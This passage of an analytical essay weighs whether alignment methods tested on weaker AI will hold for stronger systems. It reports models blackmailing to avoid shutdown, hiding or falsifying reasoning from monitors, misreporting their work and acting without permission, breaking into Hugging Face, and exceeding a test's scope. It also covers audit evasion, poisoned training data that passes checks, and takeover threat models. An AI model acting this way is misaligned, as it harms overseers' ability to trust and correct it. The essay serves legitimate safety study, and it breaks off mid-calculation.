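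Better training methods would help most in the intermediate case, but in the pessimistic case they might only make a dangerous system look safe. Better ways of measuring a system's safety would be useful in all three cases, partly because they might show which one is real. Anthropic acknowledged that telling the cases apart could be very difficult, because a pessimistic case might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful.

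Some researchers have grown more hopeful as evidence has come in. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, whereas researchers once wondered how an AI that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds would understand them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. New models are expensive to train and improve slowly during training, and progress has been smooth, so he does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

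Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also thinks gradual progress has let researchers improve safeguards along with the models. But he told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. The good results so far count against the fear that AI would fail to understand what people value. They are weaker evidence about whether a much more capable AI would act on that understanding, since good results at this stage are also consistent with Anthropic's pessimistic case.

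### The bumpers plan

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that the company's researcher Sam Bowman published in 2025 as his own opinion, applies this thinking to an early AGI, which would be about as capable as human experts in at least some important areas. Children learning to bowl often play with barriers along the gutters, so that a badly aimed ball bounces back and still hits some pins. Bowman wanted developers to build barriers that would catch a badly aligned model:

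1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. At several points in this training they audit the model with many methods at once. They might study its internal workings, tempt it to misbehave, or get it to answer in some role other than its usual one.
3. If they find a warning sign, such as a model that pretends to be aligned, they look for the cause. It might be a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled examples.
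4. They go back to a version from before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing wrong. If models keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard.
6. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If new warning signs appear, they go back to looking for the cause.

Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. Audits found partly trained versions cheating on coding tasks, and developers adjusted the training to reduce it. The released model still took shortcuts, and Bowman conceded that this could make it frustrating to use.

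He hypothesized that developers are fairly likely to reach a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. In arguing for the plan, he assumed that some known technique can reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm. He also assumed that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, but that existing methods can produce a good one without a deep breakthrough. Finally, he assumed that researchers will not soon have a theory that reliably predicts which attempts will succeed.

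The plan depends most on being able to detect misalignment. Bowman did not expect any one audit to be reliable, but thought half a dozen good ones together could be enough. If six audits each miss 30 per cent of bad models and their mistakes are independent, all six will miss only 0.3⁶ of the bad models, or about 7 in 10,000. But if one bad model in twenty can tell when people are testing it and behaves well every time, the six audits together will miss at least 5 per cent of bad models, and adding six more of the same kind won't catch them.

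Bowman noted that several of the methods work better when a model reasons in writing that people can read. This advantage has shrunk since 2025. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models have become better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources familiar with the companies' internal debates who say that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version for the people monitoring them. It is mildly reassuring that these cases were detected, but nobody knows how many others were missed.

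Bowman admitted that his approach largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He left open how confident developers should be before they release a model. He claimed that building and testing bumpers would get them to whatever level of confidence is realistic in the near future sooner than working on a deeper theory would. Someone could accept all of this and still think that this level is too low to justify building an AGI.

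### How much a passed audit is worth

Suppose the audits pass every good model and miss 5 per cent of bad ones. If half of all training runs produce a bad model, then out of 2,000 runs, all 1,000 good models pass and so do 50 of the 1,000 bad ones. A model that passes has a 50 in 1,050 chance of being bad, or about 5 per cent. If the audits are just as accurate but 95 per cent of runs produce a bad model, the 100 good models pass along with 95 of the 1,900 bad ones, and a model that passes has about a 49 per cent chance of being bad.

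Developers don't know how often their training goes wrong, but each failed audit is evidence that it happens often. Suppose they start out thinking the 50 per cent and 95 per cent rates equally likely. If their first model passes, there is about a 12 per cent chance that it is bad. If three models fail before one passes, the chance rises to about 29 per cent. After ten failures it is about 48 per cent, because by then the developers can be almost certain that the 95 per cent rate is the right one. A long run of failures should therefore make them trust the eventual pass less.

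A single failure before a pass matters much less. With the numbers above, it raises the chance of a bad model only from 12 to 16 per cent. One example of such a failure is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI dropped in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission.

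These figures assume that developers learn nothing from a failure. If they find and remove the real cause, their next attempt has better odds, and the whole plan depends on this happening often enough. But they may instead make a change that hides the fault from the audits. Both kinds of change make the warning sign go away, so developers who keep any change that does so will sometimes keep one that only hides the fault. If the audits come to miss 20 per cent of bad models, a model that passes is bad about 17 per cent of the time when half of training runs go wrong, and 79 per cent of the time when 95 per cent do.

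Bowman called this selection pressure and did not think anyone could measure it well. He thought it plausible that developers with excellent versions of all his proposed methods could revise and re-audit a system thousands of times without making the audits much less reliable. If they had only two or three of the methods and some bad luck, a handful of attempts might be too many. He suggested introducing new audits late in the process. Passing a new audit is better evidence because developers have not yet chosen any changes for satisfying it.

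Bowman also wanted a team of researchers to try to defeat the audits by building a misaligned model that would pass them all. If the team succeeds, the developers know the audits are inadequate. They learn less if it fails, because the team has tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Bowman expected the bumpers plan to start failing once AI became much better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. Such an AI might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. He hoped that by then developers would have well-aligned AI systems to help them research better methods.

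OpenAI had made this its main plan for superintelligence in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, were to lead a team that aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The company dissolved the team in 2024, when both men left, but Pachocki still lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among OpenAI's three main aims. However, the company has given up its goal of fully autonomous AI research by March 2028 and now talks of people and AI working in tandem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

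Under this plan, people need to align only an AI about as capable as they are, whose work they can still check. They can then run thousands of copies of it, which might do years of research in weeks. The copies work out how to align a somewhat more capable AI, that AI helps align the next one, and so on. Each step is supposed to be small enough for the researchers at one level to understand the AI at the next.

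The objection to having AI do alignment research is that the method is untried, the difficulty of the problem is unknown, and people may not survive if it fails. Developers don't know how much research the AI would have to do, so they can't tell whether it could finish in time. They also need to be able to recognise good alignment research. A mathematician can use a computer to check a proof from an untrusted AI, but no program can check whether a proposed way of aligning superintelligence will work. The evaluations that models designed for METR were not useful, and those were easier to judge than an alignment proposal would be. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the research without people noticing, as Bowman himself warned.

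Supporters can reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is for human researchers either, and that there are too few of them. In 2025 OpenAI called the idea that people can use greater intelligence to align superintelligence "not yet proven", and expected to learn more from experience. That is a reasonable hope for the first steps, when people can test AI systems on problems with known answers, compare the work of different models and throw away whatever they can't follow. But the more of the research people hand over, the less able they are to judge it, and they can't learn from the early steps how much is too much to hand over. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that relies on this plan to justify building superintelligence quickly, and much weaker against using AI to help with research that people still understand.

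### AI as normal technology

Altman, Bowman and Pachocki all expect AI to change the world within years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that people have more time than that. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will unfold over decades. Normal technologies can still be important in their view, since they counted electricity and the internet among them.

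Narayanan and Kapoor separated the invention of new AI methods from the making of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. In a presentation with the same title, Narayanan pointed to a big gap between models and products, and said that testing a model does not show whether a product based on it will be useful. A model may do very well in a law exam, for example, and still be a poor replacement for a lawyer, whose job involves much more than answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, lagging decades behind what the technology could do. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but in real hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. After an experience like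 that, hospitals test the next tool more carefully.

They also cited this slowness in answer to fears about misaligned AI. Before an organisation lets an AI make important decisions, the AI will have to perform well on less important ones, where people can survive its mistakes and correct them. So they recommended that governments build resilience, much as Wildavsky did, since nobody can predict which dangers will appear. For instance, governments could require companies to report incidents and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also thought drastic measures against superintelligence could do great harm if AI turned out to be normal.

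They have kept to this view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, even discouraged readers from adopting it just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. They thought it strange that a single product should change anyone's mind about the course of AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a February 2026 paper on AI agents that they wrote with others proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability was lagging behind. Few people would let an agent spend their money unsupervised if it booked the wrong flight one time in ten, even though that is accurate enough for a demonstration.

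Some of the evidence from 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Epoch AI's tests and the records from OpenAI and Google showed that AI does worse in ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. Very rapid progress on benchmarks does not refute their account, since they expected benchmarks to be a poor guide to economic effects.

Their account fits AI research much less well. An AI company can put its newest model to work the day training ends, while a hospital may take years to approve a new tool. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Because this research produces better AI, slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow it down.

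The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They took access to its computers before their developer had released them, and no organisation had decided to trust them with that access after years of successful trials. People have many chances to notice an AI's faults if it has to earn their trust before it gets any power, but an AI that can break into computers can gain power without that trust. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people noticed the attack, survived it and repaired the weaknesses, and that better security at other companies is the kind of resilience they recommended. That answer holds so far, but it would fail if an unreleased model could do irreversible damage before anyone outside its developer had a chance to prepare.

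## Do lessons from weaker AI systems hold for stronger ones?

OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other companies in July 2026. Almost everyone in the debate about AI accepts that people can learn from such failures, but they disagree about how many of the lessons will hold for an AI that could do irreversible harm. Most of their other disagreements follow from this one. It makes sense to keep building and correcting if the lessons carry over, but if they don't, years of successful corrections could make developers confident enough to make a fatal mistake.

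### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, asked whether there has to be a first critical try at all. He tied the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AI systems have if they would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if they tried. He distinguished four kinds:

- *Unilateral:* one AI could take over without help from any other.
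- *Coordination:* a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- *Short-term correlation:* people would lose control if many AIs each sought power within a short period, even without any agreement among them.
- *Long-term correlation:* people would lose control if many AIs did this over a long period.

Each kind has its own critical try, because from then on people depend on the AIs not trying to take over. But "one attempt" describes the unilateral kind best, since the outcome then depends on the motives of one system. With long-term correlation, people may have months to deal with one AI before the next one acts, so they can fail several times and recover.

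Carlsmith thought people might avoid the unilateral kind of advantage altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI. A sudden jump in one system's abilities could defeat this plan. The plan also tends to create the second kind of advantage. For example, stopping a superhuman hacker may take superhuman AI defenders, and the hacker and the defenders could then take over if they cooperated. People could try to prevent this cooperation by giving the AIs no private way to communicate, though Carlsmith doubted this would work on highly superintelligent AIs.

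Cutting communication doesn't address correlation, and the speed of people's response matters most when attempts to seize power are correlated. Suppose a country relies on ten AI agents, each with a 1 per cent chance per month of starting such an attempt, and people can cope with two attempts at a time but not three. If each attempt takes a month to deal with, three have to start in the same month to overwhelm people, and the chance of that in any given month is about 1 in 9,000. If each takes six months, three in the same half-year are enough, and the chance in any given half-year is about 1 in 57. These figures assume the agents act independently, but as Carlsmith pointed out, a war could tempt many at once, and one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in.

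The critical try may also have no clear starting point. Carlsmith expected that each new AI in a series might be slightly more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover, and that people might not know when they had reached the first dangerous one. A reader objected that people could lose control without any AI having a decisive advantage, if competition kept rewarding those who handed more decisions to machines.

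Carlsmith did not think a critical try was alarming in itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, since the water could be poisoned, but it almost never is. An AI that nobody can show to be safe may still be safe, because dangerous motives may not arise in training. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. His example was the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, and two months later Apollo 11 landed.

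An AI may behave differently in a rehearsal than in the real situation. Carlsmith thought the central worry was that people cannot practise with AI through such rehearsals, and he stressed that this is separate from the claim that they get only one attempt. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes the task as getting from good behaviour on safe inputs to good behaviour on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. The AI might have been pretending in the safe situations, or it might have been sincere and still go wrong in the new ones. Similarly, watching a learner drive for more hours in summer would not reveal that they drive carefully only when the examiner is in the car, or that they might skid on the first icy road despite always driving carefully.

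### Learning something and learning enough

In a 2022 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the danger comes from having to get key things right on the first try. He thought that if people could go back four years and try again after every disaster, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas worked.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered him that year in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. Researchers can build small examples of alignment failures and study them, and they can set standards for understanding an AI's inner workings and check whether they meet them.

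Christiano was more worried that nothing forces anyone to do this work. Engineers whose bridge keeps falling down have to find out why before they can open it, but a company can build AGI without solving alignment. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

Yudkowsky denies believing that people can learn nothing. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the remaining disagreement had to be about how much carries over from weaker AI, and that the essay gave no argument that could settle that. He seems right. Mars Observer and the Maginot Line show that lessons from earlier cases can fall short, but finding out how far they will fall short with AI requires studying AI.

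In the same discussion, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, restated his view that there is some chance at each level of AI ability of a catastrophe people can't recover from, and that work with weaker AI can lower that chance a good deal. How much depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. For example, if there are six levels and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at each, people have a 53 per cent chance of getting through all six. If preparation cuts the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent per level, they have an 89 per cent chance of getting through.

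Yudkowsky worries that the last level is unlike the rest. If preparation cuts the danger to 2 per cent at each of the first five levels but leaves it at 90 per cent at the sixth, the chance of getting through all six falls to 9 per cent, and nothing at the first five would reveal this. A reader who defended Yudkowsky compared his critics to someone who, when asked whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money.

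Another reader thought the burden of proof lay with Yudkowsky. Research on forecasting suggests that few events are unlike everything before them, so people who expect one future step to differ from all the earlier ones should have to explain why. This rule works well for bridges and epidemics, but it is less helpful with an AI that might behave well until it has real power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a patient crook who might do the same as mock dictator of a town.

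Greenblatt added that there may be several critical tries. In the plans he finds most hopeful, people hand safety research over to AI. The first critical try could then be the whole handover, the first point at which AIs could conspire to take over, or the superintelligence those AIs eventually build. He thought most of the difficulty lay in handing the work over to AIs that would do it well.

### Ways that correction can fail

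In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the fullest account of how learning from weaker AI could go wrong. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what breaks and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. AI might improve too suddenly or deceive its developers on purpose, but he was more interested in failures that can happen without either.

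People can remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, and customers still encounter the same faults. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback had the same effect. In this method, a standard part of training chatbots, people rate an AI's answers and developers train the AI to produce highly rated answers. The training removes some faults the raters notice but also favours faults they overlook, even if the AI is too simple to intend anything. The bumpers plan carries this risk whenever developers change a model until the audits find nothing.

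Wentworth considered the objection that real companies routinely reward their staff for hiding problems, and humanity is still here. He replied that people had survived only because it was hard to wipe them out with twentieth-century technology.

People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works perfectly, and the person publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing doesn't reveal the danger, because every test is about electricity. The person could ask the AI what else to worry about, but might not be able to judge the answer. Wentworth compared this to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which the lord has never seen. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says it is part of a ceremony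 for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right.

Wentworth's example of a slow harm was leaded petrol, which made engines run smoothly but damaged people's brains for decades. No short laboratory test would have revealed its effect on a whole population. But the history fits his argument less well than he suggests. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after making the additive. The next year, public health experts warned against putting it in petrol. People had a good deal of early feedback and sold the petrol anyway, which supports Christiano's worry about institutions at least as much as Wentworth's worry about what tests can show.

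Finally, people cannot find out what they want by trial and error. Wentworth took this point from an earlier essay by Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But they have no such test for whether they have helped Bob find out if Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because Bob may be just as pleased if they have only persuaded him. Similarly, police trying to lower reported crime could succeed by discouraging people from reporting it.

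Wentworth's argument shows where research is most needed but not how likely each failure is, and people can change the odds. The software executive could count complaints from customers, whom the programmers don't control. Software testers can also estimate how many faults they have missed by planting some on purpose. If they find 18 out of 20 planted faults and 45 real ones, they are probably catching about 90 per cent, so there are about 50 real faults and five are still hidden. Alignment researchers could do the same with deliberately misaligned models, like those in Bowman's plan. The estimate is less reliable the less the planted faults resemble the real ones.

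### Harms's thought experiment

Wentworth was sure that present methods could not produce a *corrigible* AI, one that helps people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms had proposed building such an AI. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he agreed that trying to make a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. But he wasn't convinced that anyone could know this in advance, so he tried to imagine the most favourable case in detail.

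Harms asked whether developers could turn a roughly corrigible AI into a fully corrigible one by careful correction. He used Yunna, an AI from his own novel that is roughly as capable as a thousand very clever people working fast and in close cooperation. Yunna reasons in words that people can read. People decide how many copies run, specialists study its inner workings, and security experts try to break its containment. Its training includes many examples of shutting down when told to and of reporting other copies that suggest a plot. It answers to one wise and cautious person. But the training examples contain mistakes, so Yunna is only roughly corrigible and might go badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

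Harms went through the failures Wentworth described one at a time. If Yunna suddenly became more capable, alert watchers might notice and turn it off. If it had a hidden fault, its training would at least push it to look for the fault and report it. The problem he found hardest was that nobody can define corrigibility exactly. While helping people think about the definition, Yunna might persuade them to accept its own flawed version without planning to deceive them. Harms suggested having other programs reword its arguments, then giving them to a council of sceptical philosophers who never spoke to Yunna directly.

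Harms treated the three problems as independent and put the chance of surviving confusion about the goal at 30 per cent, deception at 50 per cent and sudden jumps at 75 per cent, which multiply to about 11 per cent. He called this thinking out loud. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The chance would be 30 per cent if developers who survived the hardest problem always survived the other two, and zero if they always failed at least one of them.

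Wentworth replied in the comments that Harms had assumed too much at the start. Training rewards an AI for producing text that looks like the result of searching its own mind for faults. It can't reward the search itself, and faking it may be easier. Today's models already settle on an answer and then make up an explanation of how they reached it.

Harms answered by comparing the AI system to a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see into the student's mind either, but can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence that the student understands. He conceded that motives are harder to test than skills, but thought behaviour was evidence about them too. For example, someone who suspects that beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water can play the sound through a loudspeaker and see whether a beaver builds over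 it. A stronger AI system might know what such an experiment is for, though, which a beaver doesn't.

Wentworth thought this way of reasoning mostly fails in practice. He argued that when people measure something easy in place of something hard, they often misunderstand the relationship between the two so badly that they are as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one. He thought they would do better to ignore the measurement. He accepted that some fields avoid this problem, such as those where enough customers can recognise a bad product.

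Wentworth's doubt seems too strong as a general rule. Doctors who use blood pressure to judge the health of arteries do much better than chance, though it took decades of following patients to show that the measurement meant what they thought. Nobody can yet do the same for AI by checking whether systems that behave well now also behave well with real power. His doubt is therefore most persuasive when applied to measurements of an AI's good behaviour, which are the ones that matter most.

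### What alignment training has carried over

Experiments can test how well training carries over to new situations, at least for current models. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It reports how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of test, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

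| What the model learned from | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

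The advice was the least like the tests and needed far less text. Training on it also gave the best results on a separate audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while hardly reducing it. This is the problem in Wentworth's dashboard example, occurring in a real AI system. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

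In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later training. None of these documents dealt with the test situations, so the model seems to have learned something broader than a set of correct answers.

But small details mattered a lot. While preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. They said they did not fully understand why several of their methods worked, so they could not be sure when the methods would stop working. They also said the models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. The experiments show that good behaviour can spread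 from one kind of situation to another at about the same level of ability, but not what a model would do if it could take over.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The result on larger models is direct evidence that some lessons carry over, and it counts against the idea that every increase in size makes earlier work useless. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that people already know how to measure, and the larger models were no more able to take over the world than the smaller ones.

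Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was his overall judgement, not an experimental result, and Kutasov and colleagues had found examples of both good and poor generalization. It still matters that he described the failures as common seven months after their results, when researchers at the same company had stronger models to study. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Like Pachocki's similar report from OpenAI, this suggests that a method of supervision learned on weaker models may not keep working on stronger ones.

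Real incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the British government's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 look for a piece of data on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were off. The incident shows that a model in a realistic setting can do things that matter to outsiders before anyone has told it to stop, though it does not show that the model was trying to gain power.

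Screening can also fail when an AI is trying to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety check and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The researchers had asked for this, so the result isn't evidence that Claude would do it unprompted. But it matters for the plan to hand alignment research over to AI, because AI systems would then help prepare their successors' training. A check that catches accidental mistakes may miss deliberate sabotage, and a more capable AI would probably need fewer attempts to get past it.

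### Safe because it is aligned, or because it is weak

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models in July 2026 depends partly on lessons from earlier models still holding. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with those models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report lists as one limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

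METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

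If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far shows very little about whether alignment methods would work on a stronger AI, because the models have been too weak to cause one. That protection also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

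None of this shows that the models are misaligned. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. METR's finding is compatible with Hubinger's opinion, because a weak model can have a clean record whether or not it is well aligned.

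### Observations that would move each side

Both sides can explain most of the results so far. When a model behaves well, Marks can count it as progress, while Yudkowsky can reply that a model that was scheming patiently would behave the same way. When a model behaves badly, one side welcomes finding the fault early, while the other takes it as proof that the methods don't work.

Before training each new model, researchers could write down how often they expect it to misbehave in a set of new situations, some chosen by critics and kept secret until the test. Recording predictions in advance would make the results harder to explain away, as Popper thought it would with social reforms. If the methods that cut misbehaviour to 1 per cent in one model left it at 20 per cent in the next, or if models behaved worse when there were strong signs that nobody was watching, people who rely on gradual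 correction should lose confidence in it. People who expect the lessons to fail should become less sure if the predictions kept coming true through large increases in ability, at least about failures in unfamiliar situations that don't involve deception.

A good record could only partly persuade them. If lessons failed to carry over at one in ten jumps in ability, people would still see ten successes in a row about 35 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in a hundred, they would need about 300 successes in a row, and there won't be 300 generations of AI before the first that could take over. The calculation also assumes that the dangerous jump is like the others, which is the point in dispute.

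Developers would therefore need some understanding of why their methods carry over to stronger models, as well as a record showing that they have. Wentworth's doubts would be harder to maintain if researchers could examine a model's inner workings and correctly predict, every time, what it would do in situations nobody had tried. It would also help if they reliably found faults that another team had hidden in increasingly capable models. Even then, nobody would have tested a model that could take over. Only that test would settle whether Yudkowsky is right, and he wants people not to run it. This makes his position hard to refute by experiment, though it could still be true.

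Researchers are not yet close to having tests this good. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests. Secret tests would help with the second problem for the same reason as Bowman's late audits.

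## When waiting is worth its cost

Better tests for AI would take time to develop, and people would go without some of its benefits in the meantime. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when delaying an irreversible step is worth the benefits lost by waiting.

Suppose a government is considering a new technology that could be in use for two periods of ten years each. There is a 90 per cent chance that the technology is safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 in each period. Otherwise it causes an irreversible loss of 200. To find the expected value of a plan, economists multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For adopting the technology everywhere now, this gives:

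0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 200 = 18 − 20 = −2

Never adopting it is worth 0, which is slightly better. But suppose that by the end of the first period scientists will have found out whether the technology is safe, even if nobody has used it. The government can wait for their answer and adopt the technology only if it is safe, which is worth:

0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting costs the government the first period's benefits, but it avoids any risk of losing 200.

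### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for wild land that someone wants to develop. Land left alone this year can still be developed next year, but developed land can't easily become wilderness again. If people may learn more in the meantime, leaving the land alone has an *option value*, which is the extra value of keeping later choices open until they know more.

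In the example, a government that expected to learn nothing would gain nothing by waiting, because adopting the technology one period late would be worth 9 − 20 = −11 and it would never do so. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the option value is 9.

An official who forgets about option value can approve a project too early. If the chance of harm were 7 per cent instead of 10, adopting now would be worth 0.93 × 20 − 0.07 × 200 = 4.6. Because this is positive, an official using an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would go ahead, but waiting would be worth more, at 9.3. With these payoffs, adopting now is better only if the chance of harm is below about 4.8 per cent.

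The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk itself.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's earlier remark that a step's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". The benefits do have to be larger than if it could be reversed. If the chance of harm in the example were 2 per cent, adopting now would be worth 15.6 and waiting 9.8.

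According to the OECD, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The OECD also points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible. When a government makes fishing crews buy special boats to protect a fishery, for example, nobody can get the money back if the fish turn out not to need protection. So irreversibility can also count against a precaution.

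### How people find out about a harm

The value of waiting depends on what people can learn without using the technology, and on what happens if they use it and it turns out to be harmful.

Suppose first that people can stop the harm after losing only 20. Adopting now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, more than the 9 from waiting. Wildavsky thought most technologies were like this, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same of AI.

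If the loss is irreversible, the case for waiting depends on research. People who want to halt work on superintelligence until scientists know how to build it safely assume scientists can learn this without building it. The research doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it would detect a dangerous technology 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Waiting for the results would be worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 7. But if it would detect the danger less than 55 per cent of the time, the government should not adopt the technology even if the research found no danger, and waiting would be worth nothing.

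Now suppose that only use reveals the truth. The government could run a trial at one tenth of the full scale, which brings benefits of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 20 if it isn't. If the trial succeeds, the government adopts the technology everywhere in the second period. This plan is worth:

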